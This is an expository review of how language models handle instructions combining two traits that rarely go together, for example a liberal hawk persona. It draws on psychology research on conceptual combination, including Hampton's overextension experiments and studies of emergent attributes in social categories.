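# How language models combine two instructed traits that are atypical together

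## What it means to ask a model for two traits that rarely go together

A language model is a program that produces text, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. People tell a model in words what they want, and they often ask for a combination of traits. A user might request an opinion column by "a political liberal who supports higher military spending". Some American liberals hold that position, but less often than other Americans do, and a liberal's column on the defence budget will more often argue the opposite. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) uses this liberal as its leading example of an incongruous persona, a described person whose traits make each other less likely in survey data.

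Such mixed opinions are common. In data from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of people who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly tied to the other side. A model that could portray only typical liberals and conservatives would get at least one view wrong for nearly half of these people.

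Psychologists have studied how people combine concepts, such as "pet" and "fish", since the early 1980s, and they found that people do not treat "A and B" as simply the overlap of A and B. Researchers have seldom tested directly the newer question of whether language models also depart from the overlap, and whether they do so in the same direction.

### From predicted text to a persona

Developers build a language model by training it to predict text. Given a stretch of a book, news article or web discussion, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International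 AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which writes by drawing a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The same request can therefore yield different answers, so researchers have to collect many of them.

A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a web-forum argument means modelling the goals, styles and dispositions of the people in it. They call the characters a model learns to simulate this way "personas". An instruction works through the same mechanism. Any text before the answer changes the probabilities of what follows, so opening with "I am a liberal" makes some sentences about the army more probable and others less.

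A base model continues documents, so developers train it further to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example answers to imitate. In preference tuning, they train it on judgements of which of its answers are better, which makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known preference-tuning method, does this by rewarding outputs that people favour and penalising those they do not.

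This later training also gives the model a default manner. Marks and colleagues describe it as a character, "the Assistant", one of many the base model can already produce, which later training brings out and refines, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic has published a description of the character it wants Claude to have, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and uses it in training. A model asked to combine two traits therefore already tends toward some traits more than others.

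The request often comes in a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation to set its terms. "You are a helpful assistant" is a minimal one. A persona prompt also describes who is supposed to be speaking. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models system prompts that first assigned two opposed roles together, such as a conservative and a progressive, and then described each role in a few sentences. They also ran the models with no persona, and the answers did not always fall midway between the two roles.

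Steerability usually means how closely a model's output matches the traits requested. Developers advertise it, as OpenAI did when it presented GPT-5.1 as more steerable in personality, tone and formatting in its *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a chain of command for conflicting instructions, which ranks them by source. This ranking doesn't help with a request for "A but also B", because both halves come from the same source. The model has to rely on the wording and the writer's probable intent, which OpenAI gave more prominence in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

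### Anticorrelated traits

Two traits are anticorrelated when each makes the other less likely. In symbols, P(B given A) is below P(B). An instruction to show two such traits at once is an atypical pair. Take an invented population of 1,000 people:

| | Has B | Lacks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Lacks A | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Suppose that of 1,000 people, 400 have trait A, 300 have trait B, and 60 have both. P(B given A) is then 60/400 = 0.15, half of P(B), which is 0.30. Whenever B is less common among people with A than in the whole population, A is also less common among people with B. Here, P(A given B) is 60/300 = 0.20, compared with a P(A) of 0.40. If the traits were independent, 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 120 people would have both.

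The correlation puts the same fact into one number. It divides the gap between the actual and the expected overlap by a term for how much each trait varies:

(0.06 − 0.12) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ −0.27

That is stronger than it looks on a scale from −1 to 1, because with these totals the correlation would be only about −0.53 even if nobody had both traits.

Rarity and anticorrelation are different properties of a pair of traits. Two unrelated traits that each occur in one person in a hundred occur together in only one person in ten thousand, yet neither is evidence against the other. In the table, 6% of people have both traits, so the pair is not rare, but each trait is still evidence against the other. A model may have seen few examples of a rare pair. It may have seen many examples of an anticorrelated pair like the one in the table, but the word "liberal" will still raise the probability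 of the wrong column. Every study that picks its pairs from surveys relies on how often two traits occur together in people, which can differ from how often they occur together in the text a model learns from.

### Rare, contradictory and competing pairs

Liberals who want a larger defence budget are rare, but they exist. A model asked to write as one could therefore give an answer that fully fits both traits and in which real people could recognise themselves. If it fails, the fault is in the model rather than the request.

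Some traits contradict each other, so no text can consistently describe someone who has both, such as a married bachelor. Some of Lee and colleagues' eight pairs come close to being contradictory. Their strict Kantian holds that lying is wrong whatever the consequences, while their act-utilitarian holds that no act is forbidden in itself. A single speaker cannot believe both as written, and the model's best reply may be to point that out.

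An instruction to be "brief but thorough" asks for two traits that conflict only in degree. Past some point, an answer can gain more of one only by losing some of the other, but many answers are reasonably brief and reasonably thorough. Whether an answer counts as a success depends on how much of each the scorer requires.

The wording can move a pair from one case to another. Lee and colleagues paired an analyst who never omits a number or a caveat with an explainer who leaves the figures out, which is nearly a contradiction. Softer versions of both descriptions would fit a plain-language summary with one or two key numbers, which good doctors produce every day. People make this kind of adjustment themselves. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, recall a demonstration in which a figure halfway between a circle and a square makes a much better "round square" than a "round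 circle", although there are no round squares in strict geometry.

We cannot assume that results from one case apply to another. Lee and colleagues chose opposites (introvert and extravert, risk-seeking and risk-averse, buyer and seller), so their findings apply mostly to contradiction and conflicts of degree. Liu and colleagues chose traits that real people do combine.

### What can come back, and how to score it

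An atypical pair can produce at least six outcomes. Scoring each trait separately and recording anything extra is mostly enough to tell the outcomes apart. In the table, A is "liberal" and B is "supports higher military spending".

| Outcome | What the column might look like | A | B | Extra content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits shown | Argues for a larger budget from liberal premises | High | High | Little |
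| One trait dropped | Argues for cuts, as a typical liberal would | High | Low | Little |
| Both weakened | Vague remarks about balanced priorities | Middling | Middling | Little |
| Traits alternating | A paragraph on welfare, then one on tanks, with no link | High in places | High in places | Little |
| Reconciling explanation | The writer grew up on an army base | High | High | Much |
| Refusal | No column, or a question about which trait to follow | None | None | A notice of the conflict |

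Whole-text scores don't detect alternation, because a text with trait A in its first half and trait B in its second gets full marks for both. Scoring each passage separately helps. It also helps to apply the test in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), which counts a result as a blend only if both concepts shape the same property, not if each contributes a separate one. In "cyborg", for example, the organism and the machine both contribute to how the thing regulates itself.

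Identifying extra content requires a comparison with texts the same model writes when asked for only one of the traits. An army childhood counts as an addition only if it seldom appears when the model writes only as a liberal or only as a supporter of military spending. The single-trait texts also show how often the model fails to express a trait requested alone. If it expresses B in only 60% of texts when asked for B alone, the combination does not explain the missing 40%.

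The main measure is joint satisfaction, the share of outputs that show both requested traits, with each trait scored separately. It can't be calculated from the percentages for each trait alone. Suppose a model is asked for 100 columns by a liberal hawk, and a judge finds liberal views in 50 and hawkish views in 50. If the same 50 columns show both, joint satisfaction is 50%. If 50 columns are liberal but not hawkish and the other 50 are hawkish but not liberal, it is zero.

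Adding up the errors also hides whether a text has nearly lost one trait or weakened both. *C³TG* (2025), a system for controlling several attributes of a text at once, scores each attribute with a separate classifier and sums the weighted distances from the targets. If both targets are 1 and the weights are equal, a text that scores 1.0 and 0.4 has the same total error as one that scores 0.7 and 0.7.

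Published studies rarely report joint satisfaction in this strict sense. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two opposed stances each statement supported, then counted the share that supported the requested stance. If the model is asked to speak as a liberal who favours military spending, a statement in favour of that spending passes the test even if nothing in it sounds liberal.

Lee and colleagues came closer to listing every outcome. They asked each model ordinary questions under the double persona and had another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, label the form of each answer. In 45% of answers, one role prevailed and the other dropped out. Another 30% blended the two roles, 23% presented them in turn, and 2% were refusals. The "blended" label is too broad because it includes both a vigorous synthesis and a watered-down middle. The second score, for stance, runs from −2 for one role to +2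 for the other. It doesn't separate these cases either, because an answer full of both traits and an answer with neither can both score 0.

Many of the answers labelled as compromises leaned toward one trait. Of these 4,348 answers, 35% had stance scores off the midpoint, and the figure rose to 54% when a second judge model rescored them. The share therefore depends on the judge, but the analyst and explainer pair can also be checked without one. Lee and colleagues counted digits per 100 words and found that many answers under the double persona had far fewer than those under the analyst persona alone.

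The framing of the request also affected the results. Telling the model that it held two personas at once, and listing them separately, produced more answers that took the roles in turn. Merging the two descriptions without naming the roles made one role dominate more often. On a scale where 0 means identical mixes of outcomes and 1 means no overlap, these framings differed by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.032 for rewordings of "both A and B". Any single figure for how models handle atypical pairs therefore depends partly on the prompt.

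Only 22% of ordinary answers acknowledged a conflict between the two roles, and another 36% mentioned some tension. When the question was whether the roles were compatible, 72% of replies acknowledged a conflict. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied clashing constraints such as length and format, and they argue that a model should flag the conflict and ask before going on. That is sound advice for contradictions, but it would be a nuisance when the pair is rare yet possible, because the model can do what the user asked. Lee and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, well short of the strongest of late 2026, and larger ones may divide their answers differently.

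### What the human findings suggest looking for

People judge examples of a combined category against a typical case of that combination, so they consider a guppy a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. A model asked to write as a liberal hawk may similarly draw on something like a typical liberal hawk, or its output may just resemble that of a typical liberal.

People also give combinations attributes that they give to neither part. For example, they judge that pet birds live in cages, but not that pets or birds in general do. The army childhood would be an example from a model. It is an open question whether models invent such attributes more often when the two traits are less compatible.

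Finally, people overextend, meaning they accept things as members of "A and B" that they would not accept as members of B, because a strong fit with A makes up for a weak fit with B. Would a model, as writer or as judge, count a very liberal column with one mildly favorable mention of the armed forces as both liberal and pro-military?

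## How people judge what belongs to a combined category

In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected to prototype theory by observing that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis had set out the theory in 1975. According to it, people represent a category such as "bird" or "fruit" with a weighted list of attributes that its members tend to have, rather than a strict definition. They count something as a bird if it matches enough of the attributes on the list for birds, such as feathers and flying. This explains why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, but not how people combine two such lists. James Hampton, a psychologist at City University London, set out to answer that question and ran most of the experiments described below.

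### The pet-fish problem

Researchers first looked for an answer in fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Hampton's *The combination of prototype concepts* describes two of Zadeh's rules for finding the value of "A and B". The minimum rule takes the lower of the values for A and B, and the product rule multiplies them.

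Suppose people rate a guppy 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish. The minimum rule gives it a rating of 0.4 as a pet fish, and the product rule gives it 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If people actually rate it 0.9 as a pet fish, both rules fail, because neither can give a result above the lower of the two starting ratings, whatever those ratings are.

Attributes better explain why a guppy seems like a typical pet fish. Pets are typically furry and live in homes, while fish are typically scaly and live in the wild. A pet fish can't be both furry and scaly, so the idea of one combines "scaly" from fish with "lives in a home" from pets. A guppy has both of these attributes, but only half of those typical of pets and half of those typical of fish.

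The example concerns typicality, though, which differs from membership. A penguin is a much less typical bird than a robin, but nearly everyone agrees that both are birds. A guppy in a tank is likewise fully a pet and fully a fish, so the minimum rule gives a sensible answer for membership, because the lower of 1 and 1 is 1. Osherson and Smith concluded that typicality and membership need separate theories, the first based on similarity to a prototype and the second on a core definition and ordinary logic.

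### Why "red apple" is easier than "pet fish"

In 1988 Smith and Osherson, with Lance Rips and Margaret Keane, published a model of typicality judgements called selective modification. Hampton's *Conceptual Combination* (1997) describes the model as starting from a frame for the noun. The frame for "apple" has attributes such as colour, size and taste. Each possible value of an attribute has a number of votes that reflects how often apples have that value. The adjective "red" selects the colour attribute, moves all its votes to red, and gives it more weight in judging how similar an object is to the concept.

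A simplified version of the model with invented numbers shows the effect. Colour and shape are the only attributes, and each has 30 votes. Red has 15 of the colour votes, green 10 and yellow 5, while round has 24 of the shape votes. An apple's score is the share of votes it matches, averaged over the two attributes, so a round red apple scores (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 as an apple. Adding "red" moves all the colour votes to red and doubles the weight of colour. The same apple then scores (2 × 1 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.93 as a red apple, while a round green apple's score drops from 0.57 to 0.27. Something can therefore be more typical of the combination than of the noun, which is impossible under the minimum rule.

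Everything else about the apple stays the same. Jönsson and Hampton give the example of a "blue apple", which keeps the usual roundness, peel, seeds and taste. They also note that Smith and colleagues applied this only to phrases that are new to the hearer and whose modifier is compatible with the noun.

This procedure does not work well for "pet fish". "Red" specifies the value of one attribute, but "pet" implies several attributes, including a home, an owner and a warm body that people can stroke. Some of these conflict with the attributes of fish. Some changes also require others, since an animal that moves indoors eats different food.

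In Hampton's composite prototype model, people combine two nouns by pooling the attributes of both. They give each attribute roughly the average of its importance for the two nouns and drop those with low averages. "Lovable" matters for pets but is irrelevant to fish, so people may drop it for pet fish. They keep any attribute that is necessary for either noun, such as gills for pet fish, and drop attributes that conflict with it. If two necessary attributes conflict, as gills and lungs do for "a fish that is also a bird", people say that no such thing can exist. If pressed to imagine one, they drop one of the two attributes. People can also add attributes that neither noun had, based on their knowledge of actual examples.

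In this model, people judge membership by overall similarity to the pooled list of attributes, so an item can belong to "A and B" without belonging to B. Hampton and Jönsson give an example in which each category has three attributes and requires any two of them, and the combination has six and requires four. An item with all three A attributes and one B attribute therefore belongs to the combination but not to B. Osherson and Smith thought this illogical result was a good reason to keep prototypes out of accounts of category membership, but Hampton thought people might judge membership this way.

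### Is chess a sport?

Hampton tested the idea in experiments published in 1988. Participants judged whether each activity on a list was a sport, and then whether each was a game. A week later they judged the same list for "sports which are also games" or "games which are also sports". They used a scale from +3, for a very typical member, to −3, for something completely unrelated. A positive number meant that the item belonged, a negative number that it didn't, and zero that it was a borderline case.

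Most people who had called chess a game but not a sport later put it among the "sports which are games". This effect, called overextension, occurred in all seven pairs of categories that Hampton tried. Degree of membership in the combination was usually close to the geometric mean of the two separate degrees, which is the square root of their product. For something with degrees of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while the minimum rule would give 0.4. Unlike an ordinary average, which would be 0.65 here, the geometric mean is zero whenever either degree is zero, so a high degree in one category can make up for a low degree in the other but not for a degree of zero.

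The order of the nouns also affected the ratings. In the 1997 study, which repeated the work with new lists, Hampton estimated how much a one-point increase in an item's rating for each category raised its rating for the combination. For "games which are sports", an extra point as a sport added about 0.82 and an extra point as a game added 0.38. For "sports which are games", the figures were 0.49 for sport and 0.66 for game. All twelve categories tested had more weight when they came after "which are" than when they came before it.

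Sport also counts for more than game when the two orders are averaged. This effect is called dominance, and the same member of each pair was dominant in 1988 and 1997. Hampton first thought that category size did not affect dominance. Gert Storms and colleagues later found, over many more pairs, that the dominant category tends to be the one with a larger share of its members inside the other, and Hampton and Jönsson accept that smaller categories may dominate. They also mention a rival explanation, that people give more weight to the more coherent category.

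### Forgetting, scales and leniency

Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, doubted that these results refuted ordinary logic. They argued that the scale assumes what Hampton wanted to show. Someone may think a tomato is strictly a fruit but still a more typical vegetable than a yam. The scale cannot record this, because every member gets a higher number than every non-member. Having to judge typicality might also lead people to judge membership by similarity.

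People also change their minds in a week. Someone who rejects chess as a sport on Monday and accepts it the next Monday will appear to overextend, even if they combine their judgements logically. Chater and colleagues proved that, under Hampton's assumptions about memory, such changes should produce as many underextensions as overextensions. An underextension is a refusal to put something in the combination after accepting it in both parts. They then ran several versions of the experiment with Hampton's materials and eight students in each group.

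| What participants did in the second week | Overextensions | Underextensions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged combinations on Hampton's scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Judged combinations, yes or no | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Chose between "both", "just A", "just B" and "neither" | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Judged the single categories again, which the researchers then combined by logic | 5.4% | 4.2% |

The last row shows how much inconsistency comes from people changing their minds alone. These changes account for around half of the overextension in the yes-or-no versions, and the rest is real. Groups of eight are small, but the imbalance between the two columns appeared every time people judged a combination.

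The averages on Hampton's scale also show that a high score for one category can offset a low score for the other. Items that scored −2 for the noun before "which is" and +3 for the noun after it averaged +0.47 for the combination, just inside the category. Items with the two scores reversed averaged −0.79, outside the category.

Chater and colleagues explain overextension by leniency, meaning that people relax each requirement when they face several at once. A director who needs a tall, handsome, blond actor with a Scottish accent will probably settle for sandy hair and average height, because so few people meet every requirement. If this explanation is right, combining three categories should produce more overextension than combining two, and it did. With the third category accounted for in every group, overextensions rose from 34 when students judged categories singly to 53 when they combined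 two and 117 when they combined three, while underextensions stayed between 19 and 32.

### Coloured letters and cartoon faces

All these items were words, and people can interpret a word differently from one question to the next. For example, someone may think of chess as a tournament when asked about sports, but as a board at home when asked about games. Hampton (1996), in *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories*, therefore replaced words with pictures. One set showed a letter that varied in eleven steps from H to A, as its sides tilted inwards, and in eleven steps from blue to green. The other showed cartoon faces that varied from happy to sad and from intelligent to stupid. Forty-eight students judged 29 pictures in each set on each quality separately, and then on a combination such as "blue H" or "happy and stupid".

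People overextended these combinations too. For the letters, about 12% of the sets of three answers were overextensions and 3% were underextensions, compared with 21% and 5% for the faces. When Hampton changed the letters' colours to red and orange, as many people underextended on balance as overextended. But the faces, with age in place of intelligence, produced overextension in every later experiment.

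One of these experiments tested the leniency explanation. If people relax their standards because good examples are scarce, they should be stricter when good examples are plentiful. Hampton added 14 clear examples of the combination for half the participants, but this group accepted more of the original faces than the other group did, 39% against 33%. The leniency explanation could still be right only if people relax their standards automatically, regardless of how many good examples they see.

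Hampton's explanation is that people treat something on the borderline of both categories as a borderline case of the combination, with an even chance of being included. If they instead made an independent even-chance decision about each category, they would include it in both only a quarter of the time.

The last experiment tested directly for offsetting, using pictures that nearly everyone placed in one category but that were borderline for the other. It varied how typical the pictures were of the first category. Participants accepted 40% of the most typical adult faces with borderline expressions as examples of the combination, but only 27% of those one step less typical, even though logically a slightly odd adult face is still an adult face. They also accepted letters of a borderline colour more often when the H was more typical. However, a happier expression didn't make them more likely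 to accept a face of borderline age, and a better red didn't make them more likely to accept a borderline letter. Offsetting therefore occurs for some qualities but not others, and Hampton offers only tentative reasons for the difference.

### Tools which are not weapons

In the 1997 study, Hampton gave each question to different people, so no one could change their mind between questions. He divided 120 Stanford students into six groups of 20, and each group judged lists of 20 items under one type of heading, such as "tools", "weapons", "tools which are weapons" or "tools which are not weapons". If everyone reasons logically, the share of students who put an item in the combined category can't exceed the share who put it in either part, apart from chance differences between the groups.

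| Item | Share who accept it as A | Share who accept it as B | Minimum rule | Geometric mean | Share who accept it as "A which are B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock (pet, bird) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Cuckoo (pet, bird) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Spear (tool, weapon) | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Lawn mower (machine, vehicle) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
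| Cave (building, dwelling) | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

These items lie above even the geometric mean because they come from Hampton's list of the largest excesses. Across all items, the excess over the minimum averaged 0.105. Dominance and order effects appeared in the shares of yes answers much as they did in the typicality ratings. This suggests, contrary to Osherson and Smith's proposal, that membership doesn't follow logic any more than typicality does, at least when people answer questions like these.

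About 30% of items exceeded the minimum in plain combinations, but 69% did when the combination included "not". Four fifths of one group called a tree house a building, yet everyone in another group accepted it as a "dwelling which is not a building". For 28 of the 240 items, a majority accepted both "A which are B" and "A which are not B". This overlap was largest for items near the border of B, as one would expect if people include borderline items in both categories. People also seem to broaden the noun itself, and begin to count horses and camels as vehicles when asked about vehicles which are not machines.

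The guppy effect proper, in which something fits the combination better than it fits either part, turned out to be rare. Hampton found it in 8% of negated items and, beyond trivial differences, in none of the plain ones. Chater and colleagues found it in 3% of their cases. Storms and colleagues found a good number of examples in typicality ratings for a large set of combinations, but Hampton (2014), in *Conceptual combination*, notes that the guppy was not one of them. In overextension, an item usually fits the combination better than it fits one part but less well than it fits the other.

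### Quantum models and measurement error

Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo have modelled these ratings with the mathematics of quantum probability, which allows "A and B" to be more probable than A. They treat a concept as having a state that changes with context, and their equations fit both overextension in "and" combinations and the odd patterns in people's ratings of "or" combinations. Hampton finds the approach compatible with his own, but he objects that the numbers in the equations aren't linked to anything measurable in the concepts, such as which attributes clash, so the model can describe people's answers about pet fish but not explain them. The model also treats typicality and membership as one quantity. Researchers have since tried similar tests on chatbots.

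Hampton's main warning is about the data, including his own. Aerts and colleagues fitted averages from 1988 that were based on ten people per item. If half of all people would say yes, a sample of ten has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so exact fits to such numbers mean little. Another weakness is that averaging the rating scale assumes the step from a typical to a less typical member is as large as the step from a related to a less related non-member.

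Error also affects the test for overextension, because the limit is the lower of two noisy estimates and so tends to be too low. If exactly half of all students would accept an item in each category, the lower of the two shares would average about 0.44 in groups of 20, and a logical group could seem to exceed it. This inflates small excesses, but it can't explain the result for the spear, which everyone called a weapon.

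### Which of these pairs were anticorrelated

Most of these pairs were chosen because their categories overlap, not because belonging to one makes belonging to the other less likely. Hampton asked ten graduate students to estimate what share of each category also belongs to its partner. Their estimates were 80–82% for sports that are games, dwellings that are buildings and vehicles that are machines. Chess, the standard example of overextension, comes from the sports and games pair, where belonging to one category almost certainly makes belonging to the other more likely.

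The estimates were lowest, between 6% and 26%, for pets and birds, for furniture and household appliances, and for machines that are vehicles. But categories can have low overlap without being anticorrelated. If there were 10,000 kinds of animal, of which 800 were fish, 200 were pets and 24 were both, only 3% of fish would be pets. But only 2% of all animals would be pets, so being a fish would slightly raise the chance of being a pet. If we counted only the 976 kinds that are pets or fish, 20% would be pets, and being a fish would lower the chance. Hampton's study doesn't include such base rates, but furniture and household appliances seem the most likely to be anticorrelated, if we count only the contents of a home. Overextension doesn't depend on anticorrelation, because it also occurred with the coloured letters and faces, which were uncorrelated by design.

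Negation supplies some clearer cases. If four fifths of dwellings are buildings, and buildings are less common than that among the things under consideration, then being a dwelling counts against not being a building. "Dwellings which are not buildings" is therefore an anticorrelated combination, and so, on the same reasoning, are "vehicles which are not machines" and "sports which are not games". Hampton's averages for each pair can be sorted by overlap to see whether such combinations produce more overextension:

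| Estimated share of A that is also B | Average excess over the minimum, "A which are B" | Average excess over the minimum, "A which are not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Low (6–26%) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Medium (35–48%) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| High (80–82%) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

If less compatible parts led to more overextension, the figures for plain combinations would fall from top to bottom and those for negated combinations would rise. The top and bottom rows differ in the expected direction, but the middle row breaks both patterns, and each figure averages only three to five combinations. The experiments show that people overextend compatible, unrelated and incompatible pairs, but not that they do so more when the parts are incompatible.

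Furniture and household appliances did differ from the other plain pairs, because the items that belonged to both categories were not typical. Hampton had asked students beforehand to name the best examples of each combination. For pets and birds, they named animals that were also very typical birds. For furniture and appliances, they named a television, a hi-fi and a desk lamp, whose typicality ratings averaged between 0.5 and 1.5 on a scale that goes up to 3. Hampton describes such a combined category as having an "empty center". Liberals who want a larger defence budget could be another example, and if so, a writer asked to portray one would have no standard example to copy.

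## How people describe someone who fits an unlikely combination

People can describe a combination even when they have no standard example of it. They can readily say what a Harvard-educated carpenter is like, and often how the person ended up in carpentry. The experiments on membership did not measure this, because participants only accepted or rejected items on a list. In other experiments, psychologists asked people to list the attributes of two concepts and of their combination, or to rate how well each attribute fits. Comparing the answers shows which attributes the combination keeps, which it loses and which appear only in the combination.

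### What a combination inherits

Hampton tested his composite prototype model on such lists in 1987. In this model, people pool the attributes of both concepts, then drop those that matter little or that conflict. Hampton compares the process to inheritance, with the two concepts as parents and the combination as their offspring. When two attributes conflict and neither is necessary, the choice depends on how important each one is, how well it fits with the remaining attributes, and the context. For "pet fish", the process goes like this:

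| | Pet | Fish | Pet fish | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Home | Sea, lake or river | Home | A home matters more to being a pet than open water does to being a fish |
| Eaten by people | No | Often | No | Not being eaten matters more to being a pet |
| Breathing | Lungs | Gills | Gills | Gills are necessary for fish |
| Limbs | Four legs | Fins | Fins | Fins matter more to being a fish than legs do to being a pet |

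To test the model, Hampton had some participants list attributes for pairs of categories, such as sports and games, and had others rate each attribute's importance on a scale from "necessarily true" of every example to "necessarily false". A weighted average of an attribute's importance for the two categories predicted its importance for the combination, with a correlation of around 0.8. If an attribute was necessary or impossible for either category, participants nearly always judged it the same way for the combination. Hampton and Jönsson mention one exception: people judged talking impossible for birds but not for pet birds.

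Conflicts between traits had a separate effect. Singing and migrating are both typical of birds, but singing fits much better with life as a pet. Adding ratings of this kind of fit to the averages improved the predictions for pet birds.

The model could also explain dominance, such as why sports carry more weight than games. Suppose X has three attributes and Y has five, and they share one. The pooled list then has seven attributes, of which five apply to Y and only three to X, so something typical of Y will usually fit the combination better than something typical of X. In Hampton's data, the dominant categories did have a larger number of important attributes. If this carries over to descriptions of people, combining a detailed stereotype with a vague one should produce someone who mostly resembles the detailed one.

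### Attributes that appear or disappear

A peeled apple is still round, like other apples, but no longer red. It is also white, which is not typical of apples or of peeled things. "Round" is an inherited attribute, "red" is cancelled, and "white" is emergent. The psychologist Gregory Murphy gave another example of an emergent attribute in 1988: empty stores lose money, which is not typical of stores or of empty things.

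People do not seem to infer emergent attributes by thinking about each word first. Springer and Murphy (1992), in *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination*, asked participants to verify statements such as "peeled apples are round" and "peeled apples are white". If people looked up "apple" before they interpreted the phrase, "round" should come to mind sooner. Instead, participants verified emergent attributes such as "white" more easily, even when the words appeared very rapidly.

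Relevance may explain the difference, since someone who mentions a peeled apple is probably thinking about its flesh. In an experiment in *Relevance and Feature Accessibility in Combined Concepts*, participants first read a paragraph that made attributes like roundness relevant, and this reversed the result. The attributes people think of therefore depend on why they think someone mentioned the combination.

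Emergent attributes are also rarer than these examples suggest. In *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, Hampton (1996) counted how many of the 174 attributes from the 1987 study people rated as unimportant for both categories but important for the combination. Only three met this test in both orders of the nouns, and eleven met it in at least one order. Pets and birds, which overlap little, produced four of the eleven, while vehicles and machines produced one.

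Most of the eleven emergent attributes were facts about familiar examples. People know that pet birds live in cages because they have seen them there, so this attribute is little evidence of how they combine concepts. Emergent attributes can also come from reasoning about a conflict. For example, someone who has never met a pet skunk may suppose a vet has operated on it to stop it from spraying.

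Hampton looked for more of this reasoning by asking 19 people to describe things that don't exist, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. Fruit rots but furniture should last, so some participants imagined a fruit that took a very long time to decay, others replaced the furniture regularly, and others left the fruit growing on its vine in the living room. Participants often resolved the same conflict in opposite ways. For example, one wrote that a lampshade that was also a book would catch fire, and another made it fireproof. By Hampton's rough count, the descriptions contained about 170 emergent attributes and 220 that belonged mainly to one of the two parts.

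### Harvard-educated carpenters and Republican social workers

Unlikely kinds of people are less familiar than pet birds but more familiar than edible furniture. Harvard-educated carpenters exist, for example, but most participants will never have met one. In four studies published in 1990, the psychologists Ziva Kunda, Dale Miller and Theresa Claire asked participants to describe people who fit such combinations and rate how likely those people were to have various attributes.

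Participants often explained how the person had come to belong to both categories. Some thought the Harvard-educated carpenter might have dropped out or become disillusioned with business, while others imagined someone who wanted to build very high-quality furniture. Participants who imagined a dropout removed the success that people expect of a Harvard graduate, while those who imagined a fine furniture maker kept the ambition and changed the kind of carpentry.

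The descriptions also contained attributes that participants had not given to either part (emergent attributes), and ratings of the parts did not fully predict ratings of the combination. *Judging Compound Social Categories* (Groom, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) reports that combinations people found more surprising drew more causal explanations and more emergent attributes. For example, participants credited blind marathon runners with great courage but gave few causal explanations for Harvard-educated lawyers. This is what we would expect if people start to explain when something doesn't fit, but it doesn't show that surprise causes the reasoning, because the more surprising combinations may also differ in other ways.

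Hastie, Schroeder and Weber (1990), in *Creating complex social conjunction categories from simple categories*, measured more strictly how descriptions of a combination differ from descriptions of its parts. In one experiment, students listed attributes of typical members of categories such as "mechanics" and "female mechanics". In another, students rated categories on 15 scales, such as ambitious to unambitious. If a student rates feminists 6 for ambition and bank tellers 4, any average of the two gives a feminist bank teller a rating between 4 and 6, so averaging can't explain a rating of 3 or 7.

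According to Hampton, 33% of ratings for unlikely pairs, such as a Republican social worker, fell outside the range between the ratings of the two parts, compared with 23% for likely pairs, such as a feminist social worker. So people often go beyond the two parts, or rate inconsistently, even when nothing clashes. The ten-point gap may understate the effect of conflict, because students probably gave feminists and social workers similar ratings. When both parts get a 5, any answer except 5 counts as outside the range, so inconsistent rating would inflate the figure for likely pairs more than for unlikely ones.

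The students explained their ratings afterwards. For both kinds of pair, they mostly said they had drawn on stereotypes of the two parts, but they reported more complex reasoning for unfamiliar pairs. Some recalled a person they knew. Others applied a general rule, such as that a woman in a "man's job" must have certain qualities, or imagined how the person would react to the situation.

### When people start to reason

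Hastie and colleagues proposed that people first try to average the two stereotypes and reason only if the stereotypes clash. Averaging works for a female nurse, but for a female construction worker it gives contradictory attributes, so people move to a second stage and look for an explanation. In *Applying individuation to conflicting social categories*, Hutter and Wood (2014) also describe Kunda's account, in which people apply emergent attributes immediately, and cite a 2008 study by Siebler that supported only the two-stage account.

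The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Kunda and colleagues suggested that surprise might trigger the causal reasoning, and people can't be surprised until they notice that the parts don't fit. Kunda later worked with the philosopher Paul Thagard on a computer model of how people form impressions, and Thagard (1997) based a two-stage account on it in *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations*.

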